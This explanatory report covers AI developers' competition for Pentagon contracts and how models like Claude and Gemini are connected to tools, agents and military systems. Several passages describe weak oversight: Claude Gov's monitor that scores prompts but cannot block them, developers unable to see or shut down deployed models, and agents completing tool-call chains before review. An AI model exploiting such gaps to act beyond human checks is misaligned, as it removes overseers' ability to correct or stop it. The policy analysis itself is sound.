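# Competition among AI developers and the connection of AI models to software tools and weapons programmes with little oversight

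## How AI models are connected to tools and military systems

Companies such as Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok) develop large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and produce text or computer code in response to a written instruction, or prompt. At first most people used these models as chatbots, reading the answer and deciding what to do with it. Developers now also give the models tool access (permission to act through other software) and sell them to armed forces. Most of the public evidence about military sales concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.

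### From an answer to an action

A language model on its own only produces output. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, explains that even a model with tools never runs anything itself. The model outputs a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

Suppose that a supply clerk at a military base asks an assistant to check the stock of a certain engine filter and to order more if fewer than twenty remain. The example is invented, but the steps follow the guide:

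1. The clerk types the request. The application passes it to the model along with a list of available tools, here a stock lookup and an email sender, and the form that the input to each must take.
2. The model puts out a tool call, which consists of the name of the lookup tool and the part number.
3. The application runs the lookup and returns the result: twelve filters left.
4. The model puts out another tool call, this time with an address and the text of an order. The application sends the email, and the supplier now has an order to fill.
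5. The application returns a confirmation, the model produces a closing line for the clerk, and the loop ends.

A model without tools could have drafted the same email, but the clerk would have had to look up the stock and press "send".

The application's developer could also have it show the clerk the draft and wait for approval before sending anything. When the software does not wait and the model works through many steps, the combination is called an agent, though definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose among its tools, change things on a computer as well as read them, and break a loosely worded goal into smaller ones. The clerk's errand takes only two calls, so it would not be enough to qualify the assistant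 as an agent under this definition.

Tool access lets AI models cause harm more directly. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot mostly does damage through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, while an agent can break into a website itself. A federal judge considered the same concern in August 2026, in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that models can produce responses at odds with their trainers' aims, and that the risk rises when a model works with little or no human supervision.

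Developers also have limited knowledge of the tools their models use. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but customers write and run the great majority. The model receives only a description of each tool and the results it returns. A tool described as "update record" could change a shopping list or a list of targets, and the developer may not know which.

### From developer to final user

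AI models often reach users through companies other than the developer. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) describes an early example. Palantir, which sells data software mainly to governments and armed forces, planned to offer Claude inside one of its most strictly vetted systems, which ran on Amazon's cloud service. This made Palantir an integrator, a company that builds another firm's model into its own product and sells that product to the final user.

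A developer can try to influence what happens further down this chain through its safety settings and its usage policy. The safety settings make the model decline or flag certain requests, using refusals trained into the model and the filters and monitoring around it. The usage policy sets rules on what customers may do, and binds them only because they agree to it. Safety settings can hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners found a fix.

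Anthropic makes a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025. The District Court described how it differs from the commercial version. On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Claude Gov also has a looser usage policy, which by January 2026 allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those prohibitions.

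Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Updating the model means replacing it with a newly trained one. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, but by August the government had backed away from that claim. Anthropic had good reason to play down its control over the model, so the government's failure to produce contrary evidence is stronger evidence than Anthropic's word.

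The integrator has more control because it writes the application that carries out the tool calls. It can in principle log them, hold them for approval or block them, as far as its contract and customer allow. The Pentagon has the most control. It writes the prompts, approves each model before operational use, and can remove a model. In March 2026 its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, although such an order removes a supplier and does little to halt a particular use in progress.

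These findings concern Anthropic, and other suppliers may see more or less of how their models are used. Google sells Gemini to the Pentagon through its own cloud business, which puts it closer to the user than Anthropic was when it supplied its models through Palantir and Amazon. How much Google's staff can see depends on the contract terms and the network. Suppliers are probably furthest from users on classified networks, which are closed to the public internet and which the government reserves for secret information. The Pentagon's main ones are SIPR, for secret material, and JWICS, for top secret material.

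### How frontier models entered the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, but the Pentagon began buying frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, more widely the following summer. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though actual payments can be far lower. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", so the plan included agents from the start. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

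US agencies can make agreements like these under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) or outside it. The FAR is the standard rulebook for federal purchases, with default clauses and set procedures for disputes. An other transaction agreement is a contract, often for a prototype, made outside the FAR, so more of its terms are open to negotiation. The CDAO described the July 2025 deals only as contract awards made under its own purchasing authority.

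The same announcement describes several ways for staff to access language models. Some already had access through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage. Others used them within the Pentagon's data platforms, including Advana and the Maven Smart System, where the model works directly with the platform's data.

The most visible connection between AI models and the military is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened on 9 December 2025 for the Pentagon's three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on it, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes a message in which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the whole workforce that he expected everyone to log in and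 to use AI every day.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. Work to adapt ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified information had begun in February, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), and ran past the early July date that an OpenAI official had expected. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had planned to include Claude too. It was left out after the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", a contract standard that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, and Anthropic would not give up its two prohibitions.

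The Pentagon's own figures show rapid growth in the use of its GenAI.mil portal. The portal passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the department put the number above 1.6 million in June 2026. Fortune (2026) gave the department's figure as 1.7 million when the new models arrived. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, repeated that total and said that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day, compared with roughly 80,000 users of any kind at the start of the second Trump administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, another senior official said that the portal had had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The portal cannot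 have had more users in one week than in its whole history, so one of the officials was probably using an old number, or they were counting different things.

Most of this use seems to be office work. All three models on the portal are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data, and the Department of War described its version of ChatGPT as support for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning and logistics. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Michael's examples at a conference in June were job descriptions and an annual report to Congress that would take five hours to draft, down from 200. He also said that the portal had "guardrails" and that 50,000 people had signed up for training.

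The Pentagon's figures for agents warrant more caution. DefenseScoop reported that staff had built more than 100,000, and the department soon afterwards wrote of "hundreds of thousands". Many may be little more than saved instructions for a repetitive task. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of using ChatGPT on the portal to fill in travel forms. The totals do not show how many agents can act without a person's approval.

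Nobody has published comparable numbers for the higher-stakes uses. Anthropic has listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. In March 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Google reached its own classified agreement later that year. Mazol said in September that the department would extend frontier models to SIPR, JWICS and its most restricted programmes.

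### What "little oversight" can mean

Critics who say there is little oversight may mean that outsiders do not test models before release, that the public does not know the terms on which they are used, or that no one can stop a use already under way. Any one of these problems can exist without the others, and they need different remedies.

Cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before it goes into operational military use, with prompts that imitate real tasks. According to the District Court, Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. The testers are outside Anthropic, but they are also its customer and business partners. Little public information exists about safety testing of commercial agents. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 products they studied, and no public information for 135 of the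 240 entries on safety. Some developers may have run tests that they did not publish, so these numbers are a better measure of disclosure than of testing.

A government can test a model thoroughly and still keep the contract terms secret. The July 2025 announcement named four companies and gave a contract ceiling and a broad purpose. Much of what outsiders now know about Claude's military terms, including the permission for offensive cyber operations, comes from filings that became public because Anthropic went to court. No similar lawsuit has made the other three companies' terms public.

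Pentagon staff can stop a use of a model that is already under way, and their commanders can order them to. At least for Claude, nobody outside the government can do so, because the developer cannot see the use or shut it off. Agents make it harder to intervene even inside the government, because an agent may finish a chain of tool calls before anyone has looked at the first one.

### Four views

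Opinion on these arrangements divides roughly into four camps. Critics say companies are connecting models to weapons programmes and everyday software before the public can examine the terms or the risks. The Pentagon and many of its suppliers say the government should decide, within the law, how to use what it buys, and that delay is the greater danger. When GenAI.mil opened, Michael said "there is no prize for second place". Some developers want to set their own limits because they say they know best where their models fail. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic stressed that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Others think legislatures should write the rules, rather than leaving companies or defence departments to settle such questions by contract.

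## The critics' view: firms are going ahead without public scrutiny

The critics include Google employees, Senator Elizabeth Warren, public-interest lawyers and researchers who study military AI. Many of the Google employees want their company to refuse classified work, while Warren has mainly asked to see the contracts. All of these critics complain that AI companies and the Pentagon are deciding in private how armed forces will use an error-prone technology, and that legislators, the public and even the engineers who built it find out afterwards, if at all.

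### The critics' case

Toh and Ayoub (2026) make this argument in *The Business of Military AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. They say Congress and the public often cannot find out which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting, how well they work, or whether their use complies with the laws of war. The military keeps its inventories of AI projects secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. Suppliers also treat many systems as proprietary, so Toh and Ayoub question whether even the Pentagon has the data to check how well the systems perform.

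Secrecy matters more if the systems make serious mistakes that nobody catches. For example, a system might label a civilian as a target, and the officer who is supposed to verify the target might be too used to trusting the software to catch the error. Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians, even as its leaders demand faster adoption.

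Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, warned in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that small errors in routine tasks can add up and affect intelligence and military decisions. If she is right, using GenAI.mil carries risks even though most of the work done on it is clerical. Khlaaf wants independent assessors to check the companies' claims, and says such checks have long been a core requirement for safety-critical military systems.

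Other critics appeal to a right to know. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped the news site The Intercept sue for contract records. Vivian Dong, who works for the group, said in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that it wants the public to learn "how and under what constraints the Department is using this technology". Google's employees want to know because they build the models and feel responsible for what the models do, and they expect to have no way of finding out once the work is classified.

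### Google's promise and its withdrawal

Google is the critics' main example because it published a promise about weapons and later dropped it. The promise came out of a dispute over Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to develop software to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Google's part in the project, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google then said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published its AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

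In those principles Google undertook not to design or deploy AI for:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although it would accept a material risk of harm where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help others to do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
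- any purpose that contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's pledge allowed it to take military customers. The same post said the company would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in place, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

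Google replaced the principles in February 2025 and explained why in *Responsible AI*, a post on its blog. It wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had since published common frameworks. It also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape. Google said democracies should lead that competition, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

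Competition explains why a company might drop a restriction on military work, but the argument from common frameworks is weaker, because Google could have followed them and still kept a stricter rule of its own.

Google did not mention weapons or surveillance in the post, so readers had to compare the old principles with the new to see what Google had removed. In place of the list, the company promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to weigh each project's benefits and risks. It would also consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on general-purpose, widely available technology. Outsiders could have caught Google breaking the old rule on weapons, but they have little against which to check the judgements it now makes in private.

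Critics may still overstate how much Google's 2018 rules would have prevented. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and its principal purpose is not to injure people, so Google could have argued that the rules allowed selling it to the Pentagon, at least until someone used it to choose targets.

### The employees' letter and the classified agreement

By April 2026 Gemini was available to the Pentagon's whole workforce on unclassified systems, and Google was negotiating to put it on classified networks. Anthropic had refused similar terms and was fighting a supply-chain-risk designation, a government finding that bars a supplier from certain federal work on security grounds.

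On Monday 27 April, Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified work. Counts of those who signed range from more than 560 to more than 600. The signatories included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away*. Two-thirds agreed to be named, and the rest asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

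The signatories wrote that as "people working on AI" they knew that such systems can centralise power and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They gave lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples of the harm they feared, but said that their concern went further. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that they wanted Google to reject all classified work because otherwise "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This was more than Anthropic had asked for, which was two prohibitions in the contract. The employees doubted that any promise was worth much if Google could not check whether the customer kept it.

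Google may have signed the same day, at 4 p.m. on Monday, according to one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The technology news site The Information reported the agreement on Tuesday. A Pentagon official then confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, and Google said it had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send prompts directly to Gemini.

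The full text is not public. The Information attributed its account to one unnamed person, and outside support for the reported terms varies:

- **Permitted uses.** The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* warned that this wording came from a single anonymous source, but confirmation soon followed. An official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office told the Washington Examiner that the agreement includes "lawful use" language. People with knowledge of the deal gave nearly identical wording in GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*.
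- **Safety settings.** Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Reuters relayed this term and could not verify it.
- **No veto.** The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", in the wording that The Jerusalem Post carried from Reuters. This also rests on The Information's one source.
- **Weapons and surveillance.** The contract describes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, target selection included, as uses for which the system "is not intended" and "should not be used" unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The exact wording again comes from The Information, although Google's public statements are similar.

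Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, publicly gave a similar account of the terms. He wrote that Google could not veto uses, had committed to modifying its filters on request, and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, so he may have known the terms first-hand, but he may also have been drawing on the same news report, which makes his account weak corroboration.

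One person with direct knowledge told The Information, in its earlier reporting, that Google itself proposed the wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons during the negotiations. If so, Google wanted some written limit, which complicates the critics' picture of a company that simply gave way. Legal experts doubt, however, that the Pentagon would have to observe that limit.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher, many staff knew nothing about the negotiations or the contract. The researcher said management had sent round a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that never explicitly acknowledged the agreement. Google also told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, but the agreement stood,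 whereas similar protest had ended Google's work on Maven.

Some opponents of Google's Pentagon contracts left the company. Collins reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026) that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June. Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not cave, and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, maintained after the signing that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". The engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October because of current military contracts, according to Biddle in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

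On 12 November, two British unions asked a government arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support among DeepMind's UK staff to trigger a ballot on union recognition. About 1,000 people would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. DeepMind replied that it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

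### The drone contest Google left

Google has also turned down military work. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. Google's was one of the successful entries, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

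UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which carries the longer version of the Bloomberg story, reports that later stages of the contest called for sharing information about targets and for a capability described as "launch to termination". Both requirements would have raised questions for an ethics review. The article also reports that some of the Google employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed by the withdrawal, so not all staff opposed such projects.

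This is good evidence that somebody inside Google could still refuse a weapons project after the 2025 change of principles. It also fits the distinction Google drew that year between custom and general-purpose technology, under which it would sell access to Gemini for classified work but would not build a control system for drone swarms. The Next Web suggested that this distinction may mean little on a classified network, where the customer can use a general model for any lawful purpose. That seems partly right. Somebody still has to build the drone software, and Google can refuse to, but it cannot tell whether Gemini helps the people who do.

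The withdrawal is also an example of the secrecy that critics complain about. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". When Bloomberg asked, a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the ethics review. Google did not say openly what it would not build, though doing so could have earned it credit for restraint. The public learned of both the entry and the withdrawal more than two months later, from unnamed people and leaked records.

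Google says it remains committed to a "consensus" that AI should not serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". This position still allows autonomous weapons with appropriate oversight, and Google has not said who decides what is appropriate. The immediate danger may be smaller than the slogans suggest, since the DeepMind researcher who criticised the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher was worried about the precedent for later, more capable systems.

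### What the released contracts show

In September 2026 The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. Most of the pages concern the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments to those agreements. The government blacked out large parts of the documents.

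The legible parts describe a much closer relationship than a sale of software. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test data, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces. The companies would advise it on AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on "responsible AI". One stated aim was to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

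Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, concluded that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The quoted contract language does not support so strong a conclusion. Intelligence analysis can include surveillance and targeting, but an autonomous system can be a weapon, a supply vehicle or a program that defends a network. Goodfriend's other point is better supported. She notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were stressing their red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after they had agreed to help develop autonomous systems for the military. A developer can help with autonomy and still refuse to work on fully autonomous weapons, but a member of the public who had heard only about the red lines would have had a misleading picture.

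The contracts also require the companies to forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf objects that this is a conflict of interest and that the companies tend to focus on speculative dangers in their forecasts. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so the forecasts would be reasonable as one source of advice but a poor substitute for independent testing. The released pages do not show how much weight the Pentagon gives the forecasts.

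Redactions hide much of what critics most want to know. The government withheld descriptions of items later added to the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026 covers classified networks and allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The amendment's "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out.

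The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. That is weak evidence that their agreements lack one, because the government had not yet released their classified-network contracts. The released pages may not all be final texts, either. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI and the Pentagon, a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" came from a rejected draft.

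### Questions put to the Pentagon

DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon in 2025, soon after it announced the four contracts, what it had done to establish that the models could be trusted for military work. A defence official replied by email that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" as part of the prototyping effort and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle", but would not elaborate. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to requests for more information. Anthropic said it did rigorous safety testing but gave no details of any tests with the Pentagon.

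Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official had missed an easy chance to reassure people by saying, without revealing anything sensitive, that the department would work with the companies on testing. Shanahan supports experimenting with the models and objects mainly to relying on them in operations before anyone has established that they are safe. Khlaaf was harsher, arguing that the awards had come too quickly for proper testing and that the models would probably fall short of the usual military standards.

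The official wrote in the future tense, which suggests that much of the assessment had not yet been done. That may be acceptable for a prototype, and even Khlaaf accepts that some experimental contracts may not need testing first. The court record in Anthropic's case later established that the Pentagon and cloud companies do evaluate each Claude model before operational use. The email is therefore stronger evidence of a refusal to explain the testing than that testing was neglected.

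Warren's questions a year later were more specific. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements to use eight companies' technology on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms beyond "lawful operational use", despite her request in March. She noted that the only evidence of success it had offered was the number of employees using AI.

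She requested the full contract language and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower terms that it had denied Anthropic, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. She also asked about the use of AI in choosing targets, how the department checks targeting information that AI produces, and whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. Another question was whether the Pentagon planned to change Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

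Warren set a deadline of 20 July and asked that the answers be unclassified as far as possible. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the classified-network contracts of OpenAI's competitors.

The strongest part of her letter concerns the lawful-use standard. She points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that the department regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information. A promise to use AI only lawfully does little to restrict practices that the law already allows. Any limits on those practices would have to come from the contracts or the Pentagon's own policies, and she cannot judge the contracts without reading them.

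### Evidence of secrecy and evidence of harm

The evidence of secrecy is strong, and much of it does not depend on unnamed sources. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Project Maven contract with the staffing company ECS Federal. An official defended the deletions by citing national security exceptions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

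Armed forces have good reasons to hide details of what a model does and where, since an adversary could exploit those details. An adversary seems less likely to benefit from learning who may change a safety filter or whether a supplier has a veto. OpenAI has published part of its agreement, which suggests that companies can disclose at least some terms without endangering classified work.

Other facts in the critics' case are weak evidence of secrecy or harm. Exchanging briefings and running exercises may be a sensible way to learn what a new technology can do. Engineers who work alongside military staff might notice misuse that a distant supplier would miss. The resignations and the employees' letter show that people with relevant expertise distrust the arrangement, but the signatories were a small minority of Google's staff, and they wrote before the reported terms were public.

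There is much less evidence that the Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers have caused harm. Toh and Ayoub describe Israeli strikes in Gaza that relied on faulty AI-generated intelligence and killed scores of civilians, and error-prone drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine. These examples show that military AI can fail badly, but neither involves those contracts.

According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign in the Iran war, including for "target identification". On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether his company's tools had played a part in that strike, he said he did not know.

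If the Journal's report is right, a commercial language model helped to select targets in a war. That would not prove that Claude had any role in the strike on the children, or that officers would have chosen differently without it. To find out, an investigator would need the prompts, the model's answers and a record of who approved the target. The Pentagon controls that evidence, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that the models have done no harm.

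## The Pentagon's view: the government decides what is lawful, and delay is the greater risk

The Pentagon's leaders would agree with critics that they want frontier models in military work quickly and on broad terms, and that they do not want suppliers to decide which missions are acceptable. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the department's AI work, have defended this policy with a democratic argument about who should set military policy, an operational argument about tools that might fail in combat, and a strategic argument about China.

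### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026) set out the policy in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth signed on 9 January. He called military AI a race and told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Seven "pace-setting projects" are to lead this change, each under one accountable leader who reports progress every month. One is GenAI.mil, the portal for office work. Another, Agent Network, is to develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

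Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. The military would still have to obey the law, and the Pentagon's own policies while they remain in force.

He also ordered officials to arrange with suppliers for military users to get new models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Officials were to treat slow testing, certification and contracting as obstacles, and a new board could waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law.

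In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. On that reading, he accepted that some models would behave in unintended ways and judged delay to be worse. He gave no estimate of either risk. He also applied the rule to all seven projects, although a mistake in a job description does far less harm than a mistake in a list of targets. The claim is easy to defend for most uses of GenAI.mil but much harder for the kill chain.

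Three days later Hegseth explained the policy in a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law, and added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles had also required AI to be equitable, traceable and governable, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons to meet those principles.

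### Why suppliers accepted the terms

Google defended its classified agreement in April. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that selling access to its commercial models, with industry-standard practices and terms, was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The spokesperson's examples were logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. None of these involves choosing targets, but the contract reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose", which is much broader.

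Google's executives made a more political case to their own staff. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, wrote in a memo that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times report cited in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). TechSpot, citing Business Insider, reported that Demis Hassabis argued at a DeepMind staff meeting in January for helping elected governments protect themselves against threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both men were defending work with democracies in general, and neither explained in these remarks why Google should give up a veto over particular uses.

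Google also had a commercial reason to sign. Nolan notes that it could point to rivals that had already done so, and to the legal and business risks of refusing. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had just shown how large those risks could be.

OpenAI explained its reasons in more detail in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February. It said the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems. It also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and AI developers, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

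OpenAI accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but says it kept three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. It relies mainly on technical controls to enforce them. The Pentagon can access the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work on the project. On 2 March the company published extra wording that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. It also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use the models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

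Google and OpenAI accepted nearly the same phrase but seem to have received different contracts. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI had some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. Michael had said in March that he wanted to give all the companies "the same exact terms". If Bullock is right, the lawful-use standard left more room for negotiation than Michael suggested.

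### The democratic argument

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a person familiar with the talks with Anthropic, reported that Michael argued in them that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI. In public, he said a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things", Fortune (2026) reported.

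The argument is strong. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can defund or forbid a programme, but the public has no similar power over the chief executives of Anthropic or Google. A supplier that could veto military operations would share in decisions about war without having to answer to anyone for them.

Michael also objected to Anthropic's terms on practical grounds. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the department's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of prohibitions in them, including one on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He said such a contract was suited to an insurance company. If his account is accurate, some of the terms made little sense for a customer whose job includes planning strikes.

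Michael was similarly scornful of Anthropic's worry about surveillance, which was that the government could use AI to assemble bought or public data into a picture of what many citizens think. He replied that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale. He has a point about consistency, but a government can act on a citizen's profile in ways an AI company cannot, such as by detaining the person.

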